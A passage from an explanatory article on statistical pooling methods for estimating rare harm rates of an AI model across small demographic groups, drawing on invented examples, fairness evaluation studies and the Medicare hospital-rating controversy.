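log-odds for older women = overall level + effect of being a woman + effect of being older + interaction

Data from all women help to estimate the effect of being a woman, and data from all older people help to estimate the effect of being older. The interaction is whatever remains for older women after those two effects. Each kind of effect has its own spread. If the interactions have zero spread, the two separate effects fully determine the estimate for older women. As that spread grows, the estimate approaches their raw rate.

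In a separate invented example, suppose the baseline harm rate is 2%, being a woman multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5, and being older doubles them. The model predicts three times the baseline odds for older women, a harm rate of 5.8%. The evaluation contains 30 older women, 6 of whom receive harmful responses, a raw rate of 20%. With an interaction spread of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, their own data get a weight of 30%, and the pooled estimate is 8.6%. Shrinking toward the 2% baseline with the same spread would give 4.2%, which is lower than the 5.8% predicted from the two attributes alone.

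SureMap uses this structure, although it works with the error rates directly instead of log-odds. Khodak and colleagues describe the structure in terms of covariance, which measures how much two groups' true rates tend to rise and fall together. Every pair of groups has some covariance from the overall level. Two groups of women have additional covariance equal to the squared spread of the sex effects, and two groups of older people have additional covariance equal to the squared spread of the age effects. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues is closely related, but it uses a penalty that can set small effects to exactly zero.

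The same approach works for attributes other than demographics. *DEPART* (2026) analyses accuracy by language, model and benchmark, with interactions between language and model and between language and benchmark. Many combinations of language and benchmark have just one trial, so separate estimates would be too imprecise to be useful. The sizes of the interactions also indicate whether a language is difficult for every model or only for some. An auditor could similarly ask whether a model is more dangerous for older people in general or only on certain topics.

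An additive model needs few spreads (SureMap uses eight for three attributes), but some are hard to estimate because the attribute has few categories. With six age bands and two sex categories, for example, the model has six effects from which to estimate the spread for age but only two for sex.

*Rgbp* (2016), a software package for pooling rates, lets the prior mean depend on a group's other known characteristics. If the auditor knows which groups ask mostly about medicines, for example, each group's estimated harm rate can shrink toward the rate expected for its mix of questions.

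### One value for the spread, or many

There are two ways to handle uncertainty about the spread, τ. Empirical Bayes estimates τ (or the prior strength) from the data and then treats it as known. SureMap does this by choosing the spreads that minimize Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates total squared error without requiring the true rates. This method needs no separate validation data, which helps when data are scarce. Full Bayes gives τ a prior distribution and averages the results over all plausible values.

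Empirical Bayes and averaging over possible priors would give nearly the same answer with thousands of groups, but they can differ a lot with six. Suppose an auditor initially considers three possibilities equally likely: a prior worth 40 cases, a prior worth 200, or the same harm rate of 2.5% for every group. The invented data change these probabilities to about 1%, 17% and 82%. Empirical Bayes would choose the most likely possibility and report a rate of 2.5% for E, with no chance that it is above 5%. Averaging over all three, weighted by their probabilities, gives a rate of 2.7% and a 2% chance that it is above 5%.

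The averaged result depends on which values of τ the auditor includes. A τ of zero means that all six user groups have exactly the same harm rate, which few people would believe. If the auditor drops that value, E's estimate rises to 3.5%, and the chance that its rate exceeds 5% rises to 11%. Full Bayes accounts for the uncertainty about τ, but with so few groups, the result still depends on the prior for τ.

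Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains why the data alone can't determine τ, the spread of the groups' true rates. Chance could have produced any differences in the raw rates, so a spread of zero always remains possible. A prior that puts too much weight near zero will therefore dominate the result. One such prior, the inverse-gamma distribution, was popular because it is mathematically convenient. When Gelman applied a version of it to test-coaching programs in eight schools, the posterior for τ nearly matched the prior, and the schools' estimates shrank too much toward their average.

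Gelman recommends a uniform prior on τ when there are at least about five groups. With fewer, a uniform prior tends to overestimate τ and shrink too little, so he prefers a half-Cauchy or another half-t prior, which is highest at zero and declines gently. In simulations for *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the spread, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage. In a blog post, *3 new priors you can’t do without*, Gelman writes that with enough groups "you can get away with just about anything", but that real problems don't have enough.

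Another common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Its scale matters far more than its shape. The baseball tutorial uses a scale of 1 on the log-odds scale. The paper on animal experiments uses the same scale for rates between 20% and 80%, but a rule that widens the prior for rarer events. At a harm rate of 2.5%, that rule gives a scale of about 3.2.

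In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior scale of 0.1 for τ. The prior did not distort their estimates, which stayed at 47% correct for coding and 84% for reasoning, because they had 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same prior would be a poor default for small groups with rare harms, because it assumes that the groups probably differ little. It gives a 68% probability that τ is below 0.1, and when τ is 0.1, E's own data have a weight of 3%.

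Prior knowledge can help an auditor choose the scale. An auditor who has seen harm rates differ threefold between user groups in earlier evaluations has good reason to reject 0.1. Without such experience, it is better to report results for several priors. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues does this by taking ranges for the prior's parameters and returning upper and lower bounds. For E, raising the prior strength from 40 to 200 cases lowers the pooled harm rate from 5.0% to 3.3%.

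## Has pooling made AI evaluations more accurate?

Pooling puts group E's harm rate at 5.0% or 3.3%, depending on the prior, and the invented data can't show which is closer to the truth. Researchers need to know the true rates to check a pooling method, so they usually start with a data set so large that each group's rate in it can stand in for the truth. They draw a small sample, estimate every group's rate from that sample alone, and measure how far each estimate is from the rate in the full data. Then they repeat this with new samples.

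In tests like these, pooling has made estimates for small demographic groups more accurate on average. But nearly all the tests concern common errors, such as a wrong prediction or a wrongly transcribed word. A method that works well for estimating an error rate of 20% may do worse for a harm rate of 2%.

### Tests on demographic groups

Miller and colleagues tested their method, model-based metrics, on simulated patients and real hospital records. The method pools risk scores instead of errors. A medical model gives each patient a score, and a second model describes how the scores vary with age, sex, race and other characteristics. The method then calculates each group's error rates from the estimated distribution of its scores.

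For the simulation, Miller and colleagues created 5 million people with the characteristics of the US population and drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000. They tried three pooling models in six versions of the simulation. In every version, at least one of the three was more accurate than the raw estimates, and accuracy improved most for small groups. But when the effect of race on the scores depended on age, a pooling model that left out such interactions was much less accurate than the raw estimates at measuring how well the medical model ranked patients by risk. They therefore recommend checking how well a pooling model predicts held-out data, and using the raw estimates if it predicts badly.

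One measure in this simulation was the false positive rate, at a threshold where the medical model wrongly flagged 1% of low-risk people. Such errors are as rare as most harms in an AI audit. But every patient had a score, so the method could also use patients just below the threshold to estimate the rate. Auditors usually lack this information, and they can't identify near misses if reviewers only mark responses as harmful or harmless.

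Herlihy and colleagues compared several methods on hospital records of diabetes patients. They used 73,988 admissions as the ground truth and drew evaluation sets of 5,000 from them. They divided patients into 32 groups using four categories of race, four age bands and two genders. In one evaluation set, 8 of these groups had fewer than 10 cases and nearly half had fewer than 25. The model under test referred the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk to a follow-up program, and the researchers estimated six measures of its performance.

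Structured regression, the James–Stein method and empirical Bayes all came much closer to the true values than the raw estimates did, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three were similarly accurate, although structured regression tended to do best in small groups and empirical Bayes was slightly better in large ones. Model-based metrics were less accurate than all three, and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

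The intervals improved less than the estimates. Structured regression gave intervals with the right coverage, but they were at most 20% narrower than the intervals from each group's own data. A 20% reduction would otherwise take about 1.6 times as many cases. For the false negative rate, the share of readmitted patients whom the model had failed to refer, the intervals were still so wide that Herlihy and colleagues could not tell whether the groups differed. They attribute this uncertainty to small samples and warn against reading it as evidence of equal treatment.

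They also analysed 4,282 audio clips that five commercial speech recognition systems had transcribed. When they treated every clip as independent, race and gender seemed to interact. But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and when they averaged each speaker's errors first, the evidence for an interaction disappeared. The pooled estimates also moved further toward the average, as they should when there is less independent evidence.

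### Borrowing from other evaluations

SureMap can also borrow from other organizations' evaluations of the same model. To test this, Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They treated the other 49 states and Puerto Rico as 50 customers, each wanting the model's error rate for up to 54 groups defined by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the data, SureMap roughly halved the average error of the raw estimates for a typical state, and it improved the estimates for 48 of the 50.

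The gains were larger in speech recognition. The researchers divided recordings into 20 tasks by their wording, and SureMap cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on every task. Cutting the error that much by collecting more data would take 4 to about 12 times as many cases.

These figures are too optimistic for an auditor with only one data set, because part of the gain came from the other customers. When Khodak and colleagues tested the methods on one data set at a time, SureMap was clearly the best on the diabetes records and on a census task in which the language model Llama 3 predicted people's incomes. On speech recordings, it was about as accurate as Bock's version of the James–Stein method.

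Simpler methods sometimes did as well or better:

- With extremely little data, giving every group the same overall rate was the most accurate approach in the tests on single data sets.
- In the test with 50 customers, an extended version of Bock's method matched SureMap once there was plenty of data. Its gains were usually smaller, but it improved the estimates for all 50.
- When a few very large errors dominated the results, SureMap still worked well but no longer beat the earlier methods.

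Most of SureMap's benefit came from the simplest parts of its additive prior, the overall level and the separate effect of each attribute. Adding interactions between pairs of attributes made estimates from a single data set slightly worse. An auditor with a few thousand responses can therefore start with a simple model, although any shrinkage makes groups look more alike.

### The case for estimating each group separately

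Some newer tools for small groups don't pool. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares how often a group receives a favorable decision with how often everyone else does. It uses a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior for small ones. The flat prior treats all rates as equally likely beforehand and uses no information from similar groups.

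They applied the test to predictions of reoffending and of income, dividing each data set at random 20 times. A common rule flags any gap of more than 10 percentage points as unfair. It flagged one small group in about half of the divisions, while the new test consistently found too little evidence. The new test's verdict is therefore more stable, but the estimate of the group's rate is no more accurate.

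When harms are rare, a flat prior also raises estimated harm rates, because it has the same effect as adding one harmful and one harmless response to each group. This would raise E's estimate from 7.5% to 9.5% and F's from 0% to 3.7%.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how large a group must be for the test to detect a difference. If 90% of all decisions are unfavorable, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavorable decisions, before the test can conclude that it is at a disadvantage. In a smaller group, even having no favorable decisions could be chance. By the same reasoning, if the overall harm rate is 2%, a group needs about 180 responses, none of them harmful, before an auditor can conclude that it is safer than the rest, and Group F has only 25.

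*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) argues for using frequentist methods by default, meaning methods chosen for how often they would be right in repeated samples. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package for evaluations with as few as 15 cases. Arawjo accepts that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies, because they can use earlier knowledge and their results are closer to what people think a confidence interval means. Arawjo's objections are mostly practical. Priors can be hard for users to specify, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and some readers expect frequentist results.

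In Arawjo's simulations comparing two success rates on the same test items, a simple frequentist interval was more reliable in the worst cases than a Bayesian one and much faster to compute. Other Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary. But the package uses a Bayesian interval by default for paired ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, so the evidence doesn't favor either approach in every case.

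The objection about priors is serious for pooling, because with only six groups the prior for the between-group spread can largely determine the result. Computing time matters much less in an audit with a few dozen groups. However, the simulations do not test whether borrowing from other groups helps. For a single rate, evalstats uses the Wilson interval, which for group E runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. This interval needs no assumption about the other groups, but it is barely narrower than the exact interval of 1.6% to 20.4%. The 8 groups in the diabetes data with fewer than 10 patients would get no result, because they fall below the package's minimum.

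### Pooling across test questions

Evaluators of language models have begun to use partial pooling too, but mostly across test questions. The standard tool is a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it describes the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The word "mixed" means that the analysis includes both fixed and random effects. It estimates fixed effects, such as each model's ability, without pooling. It treats random effects, such as each question's easiness, as draws from a shared distribution and shrinks them toward that distribution's average. This is the normal model on the log-odds scale, with questions in place of groups.

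*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained. The second is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, but it is usually what an auditor needs to know. For example, an auditor with forty responses to older women mainly wants to learn how the model would answer other questions that older women might ask.

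For this second kind of accuracy, NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that the mixed models gave much the same estimates as simple averages but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. In the demographic tests, by contrast, pooling moved the estimates themselves closer to the truth.

Mixed models can also show where the variation comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, a model's answers to the same question were more consistent than on the fallacy problems, but its performance varied more between questions. An auditor could use the same analysis to tell whether a 5% harm rate comes from a few questions that nearly always produce harmful answers or from many that occasionally do.

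HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, fits models of this type, and there is some evidence that people at the institute use it. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, follows HiBayES's convention for reporting intervals and presents a companion tool, optstop. HiBayES analyses results after an evaluation, while optstop is used during the evaluation to determine when there are enough results. Optstop pools across the questions within each combination of model and task, but estimates each combination separately, without using data from the others. For right-or-wrong answers it uses the log-odds model, which Pilditch found computationally more reliable than the beta-binomial.

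Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the scores at the stopping point differed from the final ones by 0.6 percentage points on average. In three settings, it was unclear from the data whether stopping early changed the scores by less than 2 points. One of these had the lowest success rate, about 5%. Pilditch resolves these cases by pooling all nine settings, which gives an average change close to zero. The conclusion for the low-rate setting therefore relies partly on the other eight. Analyzed alone, that setting passes only if score changes of up to 5 points are tolerated.

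That tolerance is too wide for most harm rates, and the tool's default stopping rule is also too loose for them. It requires a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. An interval from 0.5% to 5.4% would meet it, although the upper limit is more than ten times the lower one. The interval must be five times narrower for rates below 1%, but this stricter rule doesn't apply to a harm rate of 2%.

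Intervals from a pooled model can also be too narrow. In a separate simulation for optstop, the model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data, since other models had the same problem, and expects coverage to fall for rates near 0% and 100% as well. Audits of rare harms have both limited data and rates near 0%.

### Pooling across tasks in a biology trial

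The best example of pooling with a rare outcome comes from a randomized trial of human performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

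The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers fitted a model that pooled information across all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. Its estimate of the ratio for the core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind outside the trial, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

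Pooling reversed the direction of the main result, from slightly harmful to somewhat helpful, because people with language models had done better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. These task results are useful evidence if language models help to a similar degree with each task, but there is some reason to doubt that they do. Participants got usable instructions for cell culture, but the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning.

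Nobody knows the true effect, so the trial can't show whether 1.32 is more accurate than 0.79. Hong and colleagues chose their model by how well it predicted held-out data. The alternative models gave similar overall estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed. The researchers also compared kinds of participant, such as those with more or less experience of biology, but only for cell culture, because success in most of the other tasks was too rare.

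### How far the evidence reaches rare harms

The studies differ in what they pool and in how common their outcomes are:

| Study | Pooled across | Outcome | Common error or rare harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Demographic groups | Errors of medical risk models | Mostly common errors, but one simulated rate of 1% |
| Herlihy and colleagues | Demographic groups | Referral decisions and transcription errors | Common errors |
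| Khodak and colleagues | Demographic groups and customers | Wrong predictions and transcription errors | Common errors |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Nothing | Unfavorable decisions | Common outcomes |
| Arawjo | Nothing | Evaluation scores | Common outcomes |
| Keller and colleagues | Test questions | Accuracy | Common errors |
| Pilditch | Test questions | Accuracy and writing quality | Common errors, with a lowest success rate of about 5% |
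| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory tasks | Completion of tasks by people | Rare for the core tasks, but a human success rather than a harmful response |

None of these studies tests pooled estimates of a rare, yes-or-no harm in demographic groups against known rates. The simulation with a 1% false positive rate comes closest, but it had a risk score for every person. The evidence that pooling improves estimates of such harms is therefore indirect, coming from the mathematics of shrinkage and the good results for common errors.

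Those results may not fully apply to rare harms. SureMap assumes that a single response is equally variable in every group, which is nearly true for common errors. At an error rate of 30%, the variance per response is only 1.3 times as large as at 20%. But at a harm rate of 5% it is 4.8 times as large as at 1%, so the method would misjudge how precise each group's own estimate is. The normal approximation is also poor when most small groups have at most one harm. Binomial models avoid both problems, but they still need a good estimate of how much harm rates vary between groups, which is hard to get when harms are rare.

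A direct test would be expensive. Estimating a 2% harm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled responses per group, or 96,000 for 32 groups. Khodak and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data because their true rates were too uncertain, but a 2% harm rate would require a much higher cutoff.

Simulation is cheaper, but the researcher has to choose how much the true rates differ between groups, and that choice largely determines whether pooling is more accurate. A developer with automatic labels on millions of real conversations could run the test on actual harms, but it would have to know which group each user belongs to, and any labeling errors would affect the rates it treated as true.

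## When does pooling hide a group that is being harmed?

Khodak and colleagues warn that their method, SureMap, biases estimates toward "less disparity" and can therefore make a model look fairer than it is. The bias comes from shrinkage, so other pooling methods share it. It does little damage if the groups are similar, but if one small group has a much higher harm rate than the rest, pooling can move that group's estimate below the level that would prompt action.

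### Why a small outlier moves furthest

Pooling pulls a group's estimated harm rate toward the prior mean most strongly when the auditor has the least evidence that the group differs from the others. Suppose a group's true harm rate is 15%, so that 40 responses would contain six harms on average. With the Beta(5, 195) prior, which carries as much weight as 200 responses, six harms give a pooled rate of 11 in 240, or 4.6%. With 1,200 responses for the same group, the pooled rate would be about 13.2%.

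Pooled estimates also vary less than the true rates do, even when the prior is exactly right. In the beta-binomial model, for groups of equal size,

variance of pooled rates = n / (n + κ) × variance of true rates

where n is the number of cases and κ is the prior strength. If true rates follow Beta(5, 195), their standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points. In groups of 40, the raw rates have a standard deviation of 2.7 points and the pooled rates one of 0.45. Raw rates exaggerate the differences between groups, and pooled rates understate them.

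An auditor who uses pooled rates to count the groups above a limit can get a number that is far too low, even though each pooled rate is a sensible estimate for its own group. Under Beta(5, 195), about 10% of groups have a true harm rate above 4%, but among groups with 40 cases, fewer than 1% would have a pooled rate above 4%. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) suggests adding a second set of estimates whose spread matches that of the true rates.

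### Group E and a 4% limit

Suppose the developer of the invented health assistant has promised to investigate any user group with a harm rate above 4%. Group E's raw rate of 7.5% is over the limit, and its pooled rate is 3.3% or 5.0%, depending on the prior. A more useful figure is the exceedance probability, the posterior probability that the true rate is above the limit.

| Prior (invented data) | Weight on E's own data | E's pooled rate | Probability above 4% before E's data | Probability above 4% after E's data |
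|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 195), worth 200 cases | 17% | 3.3% | 10% | 26% |
| Beta(1, 39), worth 40 cases | 50% | 5.0% | 20% | 61% |

Both rows use the same three harms, so whether E is probably under or over the limit depends on how similar we assume the groups are. With a flat prior, which ignores the other groups, the probability that E is over the limit is 92%.

If the developer investigates whenever the probability is above 50%, a group of 40 must have at least three harms to trigger an investigation under the weaker prior and at least five under the stronger one. The next table shows how often each version of the rule would lead to an investigation.

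| True harm rate of a group with 40 cases | Chance of an investigation, prior worth 40 cases | Chance of an investigation, prior worth 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 8% | 63% | 21% |
| 15% | 95% | 74% |

The stronger prior nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses about four in five groups whose harm rate is twice the limit. Someone who considers a missed harm worse than an unnecessary investigation can set a lower probability threshold for acting. At a threshold of 25%, E would qualify under both priors, but barely under the stronger one.

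Ash and colleagues recommended exceedance probabilities to Medicare for similar reasons. Congress had ordered penalties for hospitals with more readmissions than expected, regardless of hospital size. A hospital with 11 readmissions when 10 were expected received the same penalty as one with 110 when 100 were expected, although the second result is much stronger evidence of a problem.

### Exchangeability and Medicare's hospital ratings

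Pooling can also fail when the auditor knows that some groups are likely to have higher harm rates than others. The groups are then not exchangeable, because swapping their labels would change the prior. For example, if small groups tend to have higher harm rates, the number of cases in a group gives some information about its rate.

This happened in Medicare's public hospital ratings. In 2007, Medicare's Hospital Compare website began publishing hospitals' death rates within 30 days of a heart attack. Ash and colleagues report that half of US hospitals had 15 or fewer Medicare heart attack patients in 2006, and a quarter had fewer than five. Medicare therefore used a version of the normal model on the log-odds scale, which adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses and shrank every hospital's result toward one national average.

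*When Public Reporting Misleads the Public* (Silber, 2019) reports that estimates for the smallest fifth of hospitals gave only about 5% of the weight to a hospital's own death rate. The other 95% went to the national average, so nearly every small hospital looked average.

But small hospitals had higher death rates than average. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model underestimated death rates at hospitals with few such patients. The risk of death was 50% higher at the smallest fifth of hospitals than at the largest fifth. *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions* (Ross, Normand, Wang and colleagues, 2010) analyzed 734,972 heart attack admissions and also found lower mortality at hospitals with more patients, as it did for heart failure and pneumonia.

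Each small hospital had too few patients to show that Medicare's estimate for it was wrong, but small hospitals had enough patients between them. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) therefore tested Medicare's model on small hospitals as a group. They fitted the model to two years of data and predicted deaths in the following six months. They took all 1,302 patients at the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack cases, and matched each to five patients of similar age and medical history at the busiest fifth.

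| | Death rate, small hospitals | Death rate, matched patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Model that includes patient volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, when the real gap was 8.5. The model in the last row makes one change. It replaces the single average μ, toward which every hospital shrinks, with an average that depends on the hospital's volume:

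average for a hospital = γ₀ + γ₁ × log(volume + 1)

If volume didn't matter, γ₁ would be zero. George and colleagues estimated it at −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. For the same kind of patient, the odds of death would then be about 1.6 times as high at a hospital with 10 heart attack patients over three years as at one with 1,000. This model still assumes exchangeability, but only among hospitals of the same volume.

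The change greatly altered which hospitals the model classed as worse than average. Under Medicare's model, 30 of 4,396 hospitals had a death rate clearly above the national average. Under the most detailed model that George and colleagues fitted, which also included staffing and the ability to perform heart procedures, 1,028 did. Medicare's model classed all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average, while the detailed model classed 906 of them as high-mortality.

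The second classification can also be wrong, because the evidence about most of those 906 hospitals comes mainly from other small hospitals. George and colleagues acknowledge that a good small hospital's own results may not be enough to offset its peers' poor ones. Ash and colleagues had raised this concern three years earlier. They also warned that low volume can result from poor care, if patients learn to go elsewhere, and that it can be a sign that small hospitals treat sicker patients in ways the records don't show. The committee made shrinkage toward different averages a top priority for study, but advised Medicare to look first at characteristics such as the number of beds.

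In reply to the first objection, Silber argues that shrinking estimates toward those of similar hospitals is less biased on average, while Medicare's existing model makes every small hospital look average, however good or bad it is. The matched comparison supports Silber on the average death rate, but it can't show which small hospitals are the exceptions. Medicare had not appreciably changed its model by 2019.

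### Groups that are small for a reason

An AI auditor should therefore ask why a group has few cases, because some of the possible reasons also predict a higher harm rate. When a language has little written text, developers have less to train on and usually fewer conversations to test. Users may also stop using an assistant that serves them badly, so fewer of their conversations end up in the sample. In both cases, pooling would shrink the estimates for the groups most at risk toward the average of those least at risk.

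A group can also be small for reasons unrelated to its harm rate. If an auditor divides users into very narrow age bands, the groups will be small but not especially likely to receive bad answers. If researchers write the test themselves and give every user profile the same number of prompts, group size carries no information about the harm rate.

In the invented data, groups E and F together have 3 harms in 65 responses (4.6%), compared with 51 in 2,250 (2.3%) for the four larger groups. This is too little evidence to conclude that small groups fare worse or to rule it out, so the auditor needs outside knowledge, such as results from earlier evaluations.

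Both sides of the hospital dispute agreed that a hospital's characteristics should change only the estimate of its actual performance, not the number of deaths expected of it. Likewise, an auditor may use the fact that a language is rare to estimate its speakers' harm rate, but should not use it to raise the limit on that rate from 4% to 6%.

### Ways to protect an outlier

**Group-level predictors** are the remedy George and colleagues used, with data from more than 4,000 hospitals. They work well when there are many groups from which to learn the pattern. With six groups, the auditor would largely have to assume the pattern, which can penalize a group that does well. Suppose the auditor gives small groups a prior with an average of 5%, again worth 200 cases. E's estimate rises to 5.4%, but F's rises to 4.4%, with a 59% probability of being above the limit, even though none of F's 25 responses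 was harmful.

Ash and colleagues prefer predictors that a hospital's recent performance can't have influenced, such as its size or its volume in an earlier period. For a language, the number of speakers is a safer predictor than the number of conversations, which can fall when poor answers drive users away.

In the early 1970s, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed rules that stop an estimate from moving more than a fixed distance from its raw value. If the limit is one standard error on the log-odds scale, E's rate can't fall below 4.3%, however similar the groups are assumed to be. This sacrifices some average accuracy, because many extreme raw rates are due to chance. The distance is also arbitrary. One standard error leaves E just above 4%, but a slightly larger limit would put it below. For F, the standard error is infinite because there were no harms, so the rule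 doesn't limit how far pooling can raise its rate.

Statisticians developed the exchangeable-nonexchangeable model for clinical trials that test one drug on several kinds of patient. It is a mixture model that can treat a group separately from the others. Each group has a prior probability of belonging with the others and a prior probability of being a special case, with its own, much weaker prior. The data then update these probabilities.

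For example, suppose E has an 80% chance of following Beta(5, 195) and a 20% chance of following Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 10% but is worth only 10 cases. (In a full analysis, the auditor would estimate the first prior from the groups.) Three harms in 40 have a probability of 6.5% under the first prior and 10.5% under the second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that E is a special case is

0.2 × 0.105 / (0.2 × 0.105 + 0.8 × 0.065) ≈ 29%

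E's estimated harm rate is 4.7%, the weighted average of the pooled rates under the two priors (3.3% and 8.0%). There is a 43% probability that E's harm rate exceeds the limit.

The mixture's advantage over ordinary pooling is clearer when the evidence is stronger. If E had six harms instead of three, its chance of being a special case would rise to 91% and its estimate to 13.1%, while ordinary pooling with Beta(5, 195) would give 4.6%. F's estimate stays close to 2.3% because its data fit the first prior well. The mixture thus shrinks a group's estimate less when the group's results conflict with those of the others.

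But three harms are too few to show whether E is a special case, so the result still depends on the starting probability. If that probability is 50% instead of 20%, E's estimated harm rate becomes 6.2% and its probability of exceeding the limit becomes 63%. The model can also treat a group as a special case on both harm and success, which requires a joint prior for the two rates.

Ash and colleagues suggest a related option, replacing the normal distribution of group effects with one that has longer tails. This makes occasional outliers more probable under the model, so it shrinks their estimates less. With six groups, the data contain almost no information about the tails, so their shape is again mostly an assumption.

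George and colleagues' test of the model doesn't require a large sample for any one group, because an auditor can add up the predicted harms for all small groups and compare the total with the number observed in new data. With 60 groups of 40 responses, a predicted average harm rate of 2.5% implies about 60 harms. If the true average were 5%, there would be about 120, and the error would be obvious.

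With only E and F, the check is nearly useless. At the same average, we would expect 1.6 harms in their 65 responses, so three is unremarkable. E's result isn't strange on its own either, since a group of 40 would have three or more harms about 9% of the time under Beta(5, 195). Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence for strong pooling. Even with many groups, checking the total can show that small groups are worse as a class, but it can't identify a single group that differs from others of its size.

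The simplest protection is to publish each group's own data alongside its pooled rate. For E, the entry could read: "3 harms in 40 responses (7.5%); pooled rate 3.3%, 95% interval 1.5% to 5.9%; 17% weight on the group's own data; 26% probability of exceeding 4%." A second line could give the results under the weaker prior. Khodak and colleagues also consider it essential to examine intervals, not just estimates. E's interval extends above the 4% limit, so the pooled rate doesn't establish that the group is under it.

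The drawback is that the report is longer and its figures appear to conflict, so people with an interest in the result can quote whichever figure they prefer. Ash and colleagues expect readers to remember the single estimate whatever else is reported. They also note that publishing small counts can reveal information about individuals, which is a concern for a group of 25 patients with an unusual condition.

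### Is it fair to judge a minority by other people's data?

With Beta(5, 195), only 17% of the weight in E's estimate comes from E's own responses. The prior's average is close to the overall harm rate, and groups A and B supply 78% of the cases behind that rate. A member of E could reasonably object that the estimate mostly describes how the assistant treats other people. If E differs from the majority in ways that nobody has measured, pooling still treats the groups as similar and can hide the difference that E's members want the audit to find.

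A similar argument arose over the US census. Ash and colleagues recount that in the 1980s, statisticians proposed using patterns from other areas to correct the population count in areas with little data. Critics objected to smoothing data across state boundaries when the results could move seats in Congress between states. Yet the US government uses pooled estimates of local poverty to distribute billions of dollars in school aid, with little controversy, so whether people accept borrowed data evidently depends on the decision.

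The main reply to the objection is that not pooling rarely gives a small group a better estimate. Auditors usually leave a group like E out instead, which gives it no estimate at all. Merging E with F assigns both groups the same rate, which is a more extreme form of pooling. Publishing E's raw rate of 7.5% treats E as a separate group, but that rate could easily be due to chance.

Significance tests don't solve the problem either. Silber describes an attempt in the 1980s to rank hospitals by how statistically significant their excess deaths were. Small hospitals always looked average, because they had too few patients for any difference to be significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a fairness score with a similar weakness. It counts only the part of a group's disparity that lies outside the margin of error, so a group contributes zero if its interval includes equal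 treatment. Group E's exact interval includes the overall harm rate, so E would contribute nothing. The paper averages over all groups, so the model would look fairer as the auditor divided the users more finely.

The reply is weaker when an audit uses the pooled rate to decide whether a group is under the limit. If a report omits group E, readers can see the gap and ask for more data. If it gives E a harm rate of 3.3% and marks it as under the limit, the question appears settled. According to Ash and colleagues, Hospital Compare flagged hospitals with fewer than 25 cases as having too few to judge reliably. An audit could label E similarly instead of marking it as under the limit.

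Different mistakes also affect different people. When pooling makes a dangerous group look average, its members keep receiving harmful answers, while the developer avoids an investigation. The developer investigates unnecessarily when a raw rate makes a safe group look dangerous, and users may also lose out if the developer responds by making the assistant refuse more of their questions. Collecting another 200 responses from group E would reduce both risks, because E's own data would then have a weight of 55% instead of 17%, even with the stronger prior.

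## Which errors does pooling leave in place?

Another 200 responses from group E would reduce the chance error in its harm rate. If the labels were wrong more often for E than for other groups, the extra responses would not reduce that error, because their labels would contain the same mistakes. This error is systematic, meaning it doesn't average out as the sample grows. Pooling doesn't remove it either, because the formulas use the harm counts without correcting them for labeling mistakes.

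### How a judge can make equal groups look different

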